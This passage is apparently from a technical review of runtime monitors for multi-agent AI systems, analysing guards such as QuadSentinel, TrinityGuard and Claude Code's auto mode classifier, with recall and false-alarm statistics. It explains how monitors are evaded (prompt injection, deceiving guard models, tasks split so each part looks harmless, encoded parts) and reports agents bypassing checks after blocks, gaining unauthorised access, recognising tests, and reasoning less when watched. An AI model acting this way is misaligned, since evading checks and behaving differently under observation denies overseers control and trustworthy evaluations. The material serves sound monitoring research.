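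Either way, the false positive rate is based on very few errors. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 8.0% with 2 false alarms in 88 safe cases, and 0.6% to 5.7% with 4 in 176. ShieldAgent's 3.9% is inside both intervals, so the test does not show that QuadSentinel causes fewer false alarms. The uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals suggest, because AgentHarm presents each basic task in four versions, which vary in detail and in whether they hint at the first tool to use. A guard that misjudges one version is likely to misjudge the others. The precision of 97.4% also depends on half of the test cases being unsafe, and would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where few cases are.

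### What each component contributes

The researchers removed parts of QuadSentinel and repeated the AgentHarm test:

| Version | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 85.2% | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| Single referee, no second review | 100% | 74.6% | 34.1% |
| No threat watcher | 81.8% | 90.0% | 9.1% |
| All predicates checked every time | 85.2% | 92.0% | 7.4% |

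In a test with 88 safe and 88 unsafe cases, the system with a single referee caught every unsafe case but also blocked 30 safe ones, about a third. If that referee ruled as the first referee in the complete system did, GPT-4o's review overturned 28 of the 30 wrong denials, along with 13 of the 88 correct ones. The second review therefore reduces interruptions but lets some violations through. For the shop, this would be acceptable when an agent drafts a reply, but perhaps not when it sends out customer data. The shop could let GPT-4o overturn denials of drafts and send denials involving customer data to a person.

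The Qwen3 version of QuadSentinel also had no second review, which may partly explain its false positive rate of 15.9% on AgentHarm.

Checking every predicate did not raise recall and lowered precision from 97.4% to 92.0%. The researchers' explanation is that irrelevant predicates, some of them wrongly marked as true, distract the later components. This is plausible, since each additional question to a language model is another chance of a wrong answer. They also tried other values of k:

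| Share of predicates selected | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 85.2% | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| 15% | 84.7% | 93.7% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 85.2% | 92.0% | 7.4% |

Recall hardly changes, and the false positive rate does not rise steadily with the number of predicates. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark that produced their main result, so 10% may look best partly by luck. A separate set of tasks would have been a better test of that choice.

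The researchers attribute part of QuadSentinel's advantage to its message checks, but they did not test a variant that removed these checks while keeping the checks on tool calls. Their experiments therefore do not show how much the message checks add.

### Time and tokens

On AgentHarm, the agents alone used 3.9 million tokens and 10,699 seconds. The guards added the following:

| Guard | Additional tokens | Relative to the agents | Additional time | Relative to the agents |
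|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuadSentinel | 3.7 million | 0.95 × | 3,550 s | 0.33 × |
| ShieldAgent | 7.3 million | 1.86 × | 6,640 s | 0.62 × |
| GuardAgent | 10.4 million | 2.66 × | 13,302 s | 1.24 × |

QuadSentinel nearly doubled the number of tokens but increased the running time by only a third, because its components read a lot of text and write very little, often only a few true-or-false values, and models read much faster than they write. GuardAgent more than doubled the running time because it writes code for each check. QuadSentinel would also raise the cost by less than the token count suggests, since most of its calls go to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

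The researchers argue that a longer policy book barely slows QuadSentinel down. With m predicates, the search for the k most relevant ones takes time roughly proportional to k log m, which is very little compared with a call to a language model. Their formula for the time a check takes includes only one such call, but a complete check may also need a call for the threat level and one or two more for the referee.

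Guards that use specially trained models can be faster. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds per check and 2.5 seconds per task on AgentDojo, or about 7% of total task time. QuadSentinel took up about 25% of the total on AgentHarm. The comparison is rough because the tasks and agents were different.

### Known limits

As with the shop's consent rule, QuadSentinel's translation of a policy may miss what its owner intended. In the paper's example, the policy forbids deleting "critical system files", and the tracker wrongly treats a temporary log file as critical. The referee still allows the deletion, and an expert later narrows the definition to files in two system folders. The narrower definition prevents the same false alarm, but it would leave a company's main database unprotected if it was stored in a different folder.

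Like any fixed rule set, QuadSentinel cannot block harm that no rule describes. The researchers describe a compromised agent that creates thousands of empty files to exhaust a computer's resources. Creating a file breaks no rule, so every request passes. They suggest that the threat watcher might eventually notice the repetition and prompt a manual review or a stricter referee. A stricter referee would not help by itself, because the referee acts only after a rule fails.

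Outdated facts can cause errors too, because the tracker keeps the old value of any predicate it does not check. Suppose a customer allows the shop to share an address with a courier and later writes, "Actually, I'd rather collect it myself." If the search does not match this message to the predicate customer_consents, the predicate stays true. The must-check set makes the tracker recheck it when the email agent is about to send the address. But the tracker's prompt presents only the latest event as new and includes an instruction to change a value only on clear evidence, so the model may well leave the outdated consent in place.

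The guards are also language models, and they read text that may come from attackers. QuadSentinel keeps their instructions fixed, passes outside text to them only as labelled data, removes phrases that look like commands, and gives them no tools. The researchers acknowledge that a skilled attacker might still get the state tracker to treat an API key as harmless, in which case the verifier would approve the call. The benchmarks include attempts to misuse the protected agents but no attacks designed to deceive QuadSentinel's own components, so its resistance to such attacks is unknown.

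The researchers tested QuadSentinel only on prepared tasks, not on live traffic. The models are also old by late 2026. Andriushchenko and colleagues were already listing prices for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in September 2024. Newer models would probably make better trackers and referees, but the monitored agents have also improved, so it is hard to predict whether the results would improve or worsen.

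More recent work has begun to test attacks between agents directly. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that checks exchanges between users and agents, agents and tools, and pairs of agents. The paper tests the guard on prepared attacks, including prompt injection, privacy leaks and compromised collaboration among agents. The guard reduced their overall success rate by 71.5–86.3%.

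## How does watching live traffic differ from replaying prepared attacks?

Before real users rely on a monitored system, developers can attack the running system with prepared inputs, or run recorded traces through the monitor without running any agents. In the shop, they could place an order with an instruction in the delivery note and see whether the address list goes out. They could also give a monitor events e₀ to e₉ from that run and see whether it raises an alert. A live monitor reads events from actual customers, and nobody knows in advance which of them, if any, are attackers.

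| | Attacking a running system | Running recorded traces through a monitor | Monitoring real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer know the right verdict? | Mostly, though someone has to judge whether the attack worked | Yes, if the recordings have reliable labels | Only for cases that someone investigates |
| Does the developer know how many cases are unsafe? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it show what agents do after a block? | Yes, if the monitor is running and can block | No | Yes, but not what would have happened without the block |
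| What can it discover? | Which known attacks succeed | Which monitor does better on identical behaviour | Threats that nobody prepared, and false alarms in ordinary work |

A developer needs the total number of unsafe cases to calculate a monitor's recall. The developer knows that number in a test but can only estimate it in live use.

### TrinityGuard's attack tests

Wang and colleagues attacked 300 multi-agent workflows, which they generated automatically in seven domains, with tests for all 20 risks on their list. A workflow passes a test if the judge finds no violation in its response. The pass rates were very low:

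| Domain | All risks | Single-agent risks | Communication risks | System-level risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 8.3% | 9.4% | 13.2% | 2.1% |
| Logistics | 8.2% | 4.7% | 17.7% | 3.5% |
| Research | 7.8% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Question answering | 6.9% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Database | 6.6% | 5.3% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Routing | 5.9% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Coding | 5.7% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
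| Average | 7.1% | 6.8% | 13.2% | 1.3% |

On average, then, the workflows withstood about one attack in 14. Real attacks could succeed less often, because some tests forge messages between agents or put false content directly into an agent's memory, and a real attacker would first have to gain that access. The rates also depend on the judge's accuracy, which Wang and colleagues leave for future work to study systematically. If the judge flags harmless responses, the workflows look weaker than they are.

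They also tested four example systems built with AG2. One writes and runs code for financial analysis, one drafts a design for a computer game, one plans trips, and one researches a topic on the web. Adding up the passes for each level gives:

| System | Single-agent (of 42) | Communication (of 40) | System-level (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Game design | 4 | 5 | 0 |
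| Travel planner | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Deep research | 13 | 5 | 2 |

All four systems failed every test for prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and malicious propagation. The research system did best overall, partly because it passed six of its eight hallucination tests. Wang and colleagues credit its arrangement of researcher and reviewer agents. This is plausible, but the four systems differ in many other ways, and each risk had only three to eight test cases. Some failures may also reflect the same flaw counted more than once. For example, every system failed all six tests for insufficient monitoring, but a system that keeps no proper logs would presumably fail such a test every time.

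These results measure how well the agents withstand attacks, not how well the monitors detect them. Wang and colleagues write that live monitoring detects novel threats that appear only in real use, but they report no recall, false positive rate or detection delay for their live monitors, so this is a design aim and not a finding. The attack tests can't show how well the monitors work either, because the tests and the monitors share the same judging logic. If that logic misses a certain kind of violation, the system passes the test and the live monitor raises no alert.

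### Testing monitors on recorded traces

A developer needs cases with known answers to measure a monitor, and recordings can supply thousands of them. Kekatos and colleagues worked entirely from recordings. Their five approval rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. Their main test used 6,803 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Of these, 123 were harmless and 6,680 contained a planted instruction, which the agent carried out in 1,931 cases. A script turned each risky tool call into a typed event, such as a payment or a deletion, and dropped calls that only read data. An existing monitoring program then checked the events against the rules, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the benchmark's labels.

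The test used recordings partly because the benchmarks already include them, so it needs neither a live agent nor a language model, and other researchers can repeat it. Recorded behaviour also stays the same, whereas a live agent acts partly at random and may adapt to a monitor. That makes it hard to tell whether two monitors differ or simply saw different runs.

One comparison applied two payment rules to exactly the same payments from AgentDojo's banking tasks, so chance differences in the agent's behaviour can't explain the difference in results. The broad rule flagged every payment without an earlier approval, and the narrow rule flagged only payments to recipients who had not appeared in earlier account data. The narrow rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of 25 harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

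The results still depend heavily on whose behaviour was recorded. Across 22 models in AgentDojo, the five rules detected between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks. On R-Judge, a collection where the danger often lies in the content of a text, they flagged only 23.6% of the 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of the 270 safe ones.

Recordings may also lack the user approvals that are common in real use. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so the user never can approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a collection of 1,980 recorded airline and retail conversations. In 52.5% of these, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. A rule about approvals could therefore work much better in real use than AgentDojo suggests, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks to test this on. None of the three attack collections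 records real times, so a replay can show how many events precede an alert but not how many seconds pass.

Researchers can fill some gaps by writing new endings for old runs. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) cut AgentDojo runs off just after a planted instruction had reached the agent. They then had a language model, Gemma 4, write three kinds of ending, in which the agent carried out both the planted instruction and the user's task, only the planted instruction, or only the user's task. The beginnings were the same, so a monitor couldn't succeed merely by detecting that an attack was present. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 at ranking unsafe traces above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99.

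About two thirds of these 2,828 traces are unsafe, but Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in reality. They therefore measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, since precision would change with the base rate. They also expect benchmark results to overestimate safety, because a benchmark can include only the harmful aims its designers thought of, and real attackers can invent others.

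### What an agent does after a block

Suppose a monitor reading the recorded attack on the shop would have blocked the email at e₈. The recording still continues with e₉, the mail service's confirmation, which could not follow a blocked email. In a live run, the email agent would receive a refusal instead. It might then report the problem to the coordinator, or it might split the list into 50 short emails that each look harmless.

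Real agents work around obstacles. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose command to release software failed a check, so it ran the command again with an option that skipped the check. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked that attempt, which was far riskier than the original upload.

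The classifier is part of Claude Code's auto mode, where it approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. When it blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to take over, and the program stops if nobody is present. A replay tests only the classifier's verdict, but how much harm a block prevents also depends on what happens after it.

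The same problem affects false alarms. The rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, but this doesn't mean that many tasks would have failed. According to Anthropic, an agent that is wrongly blocked usually finds another way, so the block adds one retry.

Replay can at least show whether there would have been time to act. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call. Kekatos and colleagues leave open whether a block at those points would have stopped the agent. There is reason for caution, because ShieldAgent was highly accurate on recorded runs but did not keep a working agent from breaking policies.

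An attack test can include the agent's reaction if the monitor runs during the test and can block. Anthropic commissioned such a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. A test provides very little information about a monitor when the agent almost never fails without it.

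### Agents that suspect a test

An attack test can also mislead if the agent recognises it and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models before their release and reported its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

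A model can consider this possibility and still act as it would with a real user, so the 96% doesn't show how much behaviour changed. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 provide more direct evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that these audits used tools that examine a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe, so cheema argues that readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

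XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, which both ran such tests, disagree on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to notice a test.

If agents behave better in tests, developers will underestimate how many violations a live monitor will face. Recorded tests have the same weakness if the agents may have recognised them as tests. Live monitoring avoids part of the problem because the tasks are real, but agents may still react to the monitor. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

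Agents can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. AISI paused its riskiest security tests after agents it was testing took action against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring of evaluations among the changes it made before resuming those tests. Attack tests on agents with internet access can therefore need live monitoring too.

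### Measurements on real tool calls

Anthropic has tested the auto mode classifier on tool calls from real work. Its fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They don't read tool results, which may contain planted instructions, or the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to allow a dangerous call.

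Anthropic reports these error rates for a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Data | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

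The classifier's miss rate was about three times as high for real dangerous actions as for synthetic ones. Part of the difference is probably due to the type of danger, since the synthetic cases were all data leaks. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Synthetic attacks on the shop would likewise be a poor test of whether a monitor can tell what a customer has agreed to.

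The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. How Anthropic found the 52 actions may matter more. Either an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the set contains no dangerous actions that went unnoticed. Such actions probably exist, since users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

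The figures also cover tool calls in general, and Anthropic gives no separate error rates for handoffs between agents, the part of the design most relevant to a multi-agent system. Claude Code runs the classifier when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent and again when the sub-agent returns its results. The check on delegation is necessary because the sub-agent's monitor receives the orchestrator's instruction as if the user had written it.

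In August 2026, Anthropic added a comparison based on customers' sessions from May and June. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This evidence comes from real use, but it covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions was flagged in each mode. If, for example, the safety systems had flagged one in 300 manual sessions and one in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have appeared in 0.021% of all manual sessions (6.3% of 1/300) and 0.024% of all auto mode sessions (2.4% of 1/100), and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different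 tasks.

### Estimating how much a live monitor misses

A reviewer can read every alert and count how many are correct. Missed violations are in the runs that produced no alert, and the simplest way to estimate how many there are is to read a random sample of those runs.

Suppose the shop handles 100,000 runs in a month. Its monitor flags 500, and reviewers confirm that 80 of these are unsafe. They then read 1,000 of the other 99,500 runs at random and find one violation. This suggests about 99.5 missed violations, so

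recall ≈ 80 / (80 + 99.5) ≈ 45%.

The estimate is extremely uncertain because it rests on a single case. The 95% confidence interval for one violation in 1,000 runs is about 0.0025% to 0.56%, which means between 3 and 554 missed violations and a recall between 13% and 97%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read about 28,000 unflagged runs and find no violations. This assumes they would recognise any violation they read.

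The shop could use its reviewers better by sampling risky runs more heavily. It might audit one in ten unflagged runs that sent an email outside the shop and one in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate total violations in unflagged runs, it would count each violation found in the first group as ten and each one found in the second as 1,000. This works well if most violations involve email, but finding a single leak through another route would still add 1,000 to the estimate.

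A second, broader search can find incidents that the first one missed, even without random sampling. Anthropic initially scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the four unauthorised intrusions and found three of them. The fourth was in transcripts that the scan had not covered. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The new scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of recall, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

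With planted test cases, the shop would not need a long search for rare violations. It could create a list of fictitious customers and have an agent try to email it to an address the shop controls, which would put no real customer at risk. If the monitor caught 180 of 200 such attempts, its recall on planted cases would be 90%.

Anthropic used a similar method to compare the auto mode classifier with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). In sessions with more than 50 earlier requests, the testers rejected only about 5%. They worked in a prepared environment and might have been more careful on their own projects.

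The AI safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Planted cases can be harder to catch than real violations, as Anthropic believes Apollo's attacks are, or easier, as the synthetic data leaks may have been. They are most useful for showing whether a monitor has become better or worse since the last test.

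Before letting a new monitor block anything, the shop could run it silently, recording its verdicts without acting on them. This would show how many ordinary emails the monitor would have stopped, without affecting customers. The shop could also compare the verdicts with violations discovered in other ways. If customers reported ten leaks and the monitor had silently flagged seven of them, its estimated recall would be 70%, provided that customers are no more likely to notice the leaks the monitor catches than the leaks it misses. The shop would have to keep its existing protections in place during this trial, because a silent monitor doesn't block leaks.

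Running the monitor silently can't show how the agents respond to a block. The shop could let the monitor block in a randomly chosen tenth of runs and compare the outcomes with the rest. Random assignment would make the two groups similar, which can't be assumed for Claude Code users, who chose their own mode. If reviewers then audited a random sample of runs from each group, flagged or not, the comparison wouldn't depend on which runs the monitor flagged.

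## Which unsafe behaviour do the monitors fail to cover?

Four things have to happen before a monitor can catch a violation. The instrumentation has to record the event, an active monitor has to read it, one of that monitor's predicates has to describe the risk, and the judge has to decide correctly. With invented shares for each step, 1,000 violations might fare like this:

| Step | Share that passes | Violations left |
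|---|---|---|
| The instrumentation records the event | 95% | 950 |
| An active monitor reads it | 90% | 855 |
| A predicate describes the risk | 80% | 684 |
| The judge decides correctly | 90% | 616 |

Coverage is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 62%, although no step loses more than a fifth of the violations that reach it. Each factor is the share of violations that pass a step, among those that passed all earlier steps, so multiplying the factors does not assume that the steps fail independently.

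In this example, missing predicates cause 171 of the 384 misses, and judge errors cause only 68. A perfect judge would raise coverage to 68%, while predicates for 95% of the violations would raise it to 73%. Tests on prepared attacks mostly measure the judge, because test designers usually supply a complete record and a policy that covers the attack. A monitor with 90% recall in such a test could still miss more than a third of the violations in the shop.

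OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package service that no message hook covered. TrinityGuard's progressive mode can leave a specialist monitor switched off during an attack. QuadSentinel has no rule against creating thousands of empty files, and its tracker can keep an outdated value for a predicate it did not recheck.

### Tasks split so that each part looks harmless

Some harmful tasks involve no single step that a monitor would flag. Suppose the shop runs three copies of its database agent, and a dishonest employee gives each copy a different request. The first lists orders that included a watch worth more than €5,000, the second looks up delivery addresses for a range of order numbers, and the third lists customers who have paused deliveries because they are on holiday. The shop's staff need all of this information for ordinary work, but a burglar could use the combined answers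 to find empty houses that contain an expensive watch.

Pramod and colleagues call this a decomposition attack. Let h be the harmful aim and q₁, …, q_k the requests. The attack satisfies

q₁ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i,

where ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". A monitor that judges each request separately can be right every time and still miss the attack.

Pramod and colleagues also extend the definition to several agents. Each agent has its own trace, and when an orchestrator writes to a sub-agent, the message appears in both traces. In the sub-agent's trace, the orchestrator takes the place of the user. If the orchestrator sends each qᵢ to a different sub-agent, the sub-agents' traces are enough for h together but not individually. A monitor that reads only one of these traces has the same problem as one that reads only one message of a conversation. They suggest watching the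 orchestrator's own trace, which contains every request. They did not test this extension, and it would not help against the dishonest employee, who split the task himself.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, which used this method. The group posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. It tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation.

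In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign in which an external orchestrator split up the work. They write that Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. When attackers run the orchestrator themselves, the provider may have only the sub-agents' traces. We cannot tell from this campaign how many similar ones have gone unnoticed.

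### Split tasks within one conversation

Pramod and colleagues tested tasks split into several requests, all sent by one user to one agent. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. Gemma 4 played the agent and simulated its tools. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

Besides recall, they measured whether a monitor's first flag fell inside a "harm window". The window runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful to the tool call that carries out the overall aim. In one conversation, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would be too late, and a flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had not yet done anything wrong.

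| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model call selects from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Access to earlier messages clearly helps. Gemma 4 wrote the conversations and was also the judge for these figures, which could have made the task easier. But both monitors that read the whole conversation still separated harmful from harmless tasks well when the judge was a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters.

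Nearly all the flags outside the window came too early, often at a preparatory step, though a shop might welcome an early warning. Some of the recall in the table probably comes from monitors reacting to the subject of a conversation rather than to what the agent does. When the researchers rewrote the harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of them with most models.

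### What a joint view adds and what it costs

A monitor with a joint view reads the traces of all the agents together. In the shop, it could detect that three requests from the same employee concern the same customers. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that read each agent's trajectory separately fail against split tasks.

The simplest joint monitor would reread everything so far whenever a new event arrives, so the number of tokens it reads would grow quickly. Suppose three copies of the database agent each produce ten events of 200 tokens. Reading one trace this way takes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens, so reading all three separately takes 33,000. If the monitor merges them into one trace of 30 events, it has to read 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 93,000 tokens. With n traces of equal length, reading them jointly takes about n times as many tokens as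 reading them separately, so a team of a thousand agents would require nearly a thousand times as many. The judge would also have to find a few related events among many unrelated ones.

Brown and colleagues avoid most of this work by closely reading only the most suspicious requests. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then embeds the request and its context and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from other accounts. If a request looks suspicious by itself, or several moderately suspicious requests collect in its cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests pass with almost no added delay.

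To test the system, they built an attack that distributes security tasks among sub-agents, each with its own context. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one context at a time caught this attack only 20% of the time, although it caught nearly every attack that was split within a single conversation. They then hid such attacks in simulated traffic. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests:

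| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The joint view helps in both settings, but it still misses a third of the campaigns when there are 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Attacks would usually be much rarer in real traffic, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The method also depends on the parts of an attack resembling each other. The employee's questions about watches, addresses and holidays might well land in three different clusters. The shop could group requests by employee instead, but this would miss several employees working together.

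Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit that no improvement to the judge can remove. For a monitor that reads one part of a split attack,

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the parts of attacks differ statistically from ordinary traffic in the monitor's view. It is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.03 and the monitor flags 2% of harmless messages, it can flag at most 5% of the harmful parts. Small differences can add up over many parts, which is why clusters of weak signals can help.

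Reading all the parts may still not be enough. In one of Hu and Wang's experiments, the attack consisted of three encoded parts. A monitor that read all the parts without knowing the encoding stopped none of 50 attacks, while one that had the encoding stopped all 50. The experiments concern hidden program code, and Hu and Wang leave attacks in ordinary language largely open. Nothing is encoded in the employee's case, but the judge would still have to realise that the three answers are dangerous together.

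### A proposed limit for fixed rules

If attackers vary their methods, a fixed set of rules may cover only a small share of attacks. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, tries to turn this idea into a mathematical bound. The paper describes each attack by a pattern, which consists of a trigger and a forbidden action that follows within a few steps, such as a balance check followed by a delayed transfer. Let p₁ be the share of attacks that use the most common pattern, p₂ the share of the next most common, and so on. The theorem states that a monitor with n rules has

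recall ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Each rule catches one pattern, so n rules catch at most n patterns. Each attack belongs to at most one pattern, so the rules catch the most attacks when they cover the n most common patterns. If three patterns account for 50%, 20% and 10% of attacks, two rules can catch at most 70%.

Zhang connects this bound to Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which measures in bits how widely the attacks are spread. H is 0 if all attacks use one pattern and 3 if they are spread evenly over eight. The paper's claim is that high entropy makes it impossible for a small set of rules to achieve good recall.

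For the experiment, Zhang derived eight rules from 847 recorded attacks on GPT-4o mini in AgentDojo, then ran the same set of attacks against eight models:

| Model | Entropy (bits) | Stated ceiling for eight rules | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
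| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

Recall falls as entropy rises (r = −0.87). A ranking of the models by general capability did not predict recall. A developer who tested these rules only on DeepSeek's model would expect them to catch three attacks in four, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash they caught about one in 16.

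However, the theorem does not explain this result. Its proof assumes that each rule catches only one pattern, so the bound does not apply to broader predicates. The shop's predicate φ, that a customer's personal data goes only to that customer, applies whether the email agent got the data from a query, a message or an old file. If each of these routes counts as a separate pattern, one rule covers all of them. Broad rules tend to flag more harmless actions, but that limit is separate from the theorem's.

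Nor does high entropy by itself imply low coverage. Suppose 90% of attacks use one pattern and the other 10% are spread evenly over 1,024 patterns. Then

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 10,240 ≈ 0.14 + 1.33 = 1.47 bits.

A single rule still covers 90% of the attacks, which contradicts the paper's corollary that one rule can cover at most half of the attacks once entropy reaches 1 bit. If the common pattern accounts for 80% of attacks instead, entropy is about 2.72 bits. Zhang proposes measuring entropy before deployment and expecting recall below 20% whenever entropy exceeds 2 bits, but one well-chosen rule would catch 80% of these attacks.

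Low entropy, on the other hand, guarantees that a few rules can cover a large share of cases, because the most common pattern has a share of at least 2^(−H), which is 85% at 0.24 bits. When entropy is high, a developer should look at the shares of the individual patterns instead.

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also inconsistent. Zhang sorts 135 missed attacks into seven clusters of 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6 attacks, plus 81 that resemble no other. The clusters contain 54 attacks, or 40% of the total, so eight rules could cover at least 40%, not the stated 27%. The stated entropy of 2.81 bits matches seven equal clusters if the other 81 attacks are left out. Counting each of those 81 as a separate pattern gives about 5.9 bits.

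These patterns come only from attacks that the monitor missed, whereas a ceiling on recall must account for all attacks. Zhang found that new rules derived from attacks on Gemini did not improve recall at all, and attributes this to the ceiling. But even if 27% were the correct ceiling, it cannot explain the lack of improvement, because the monitor's recall was only 6%.

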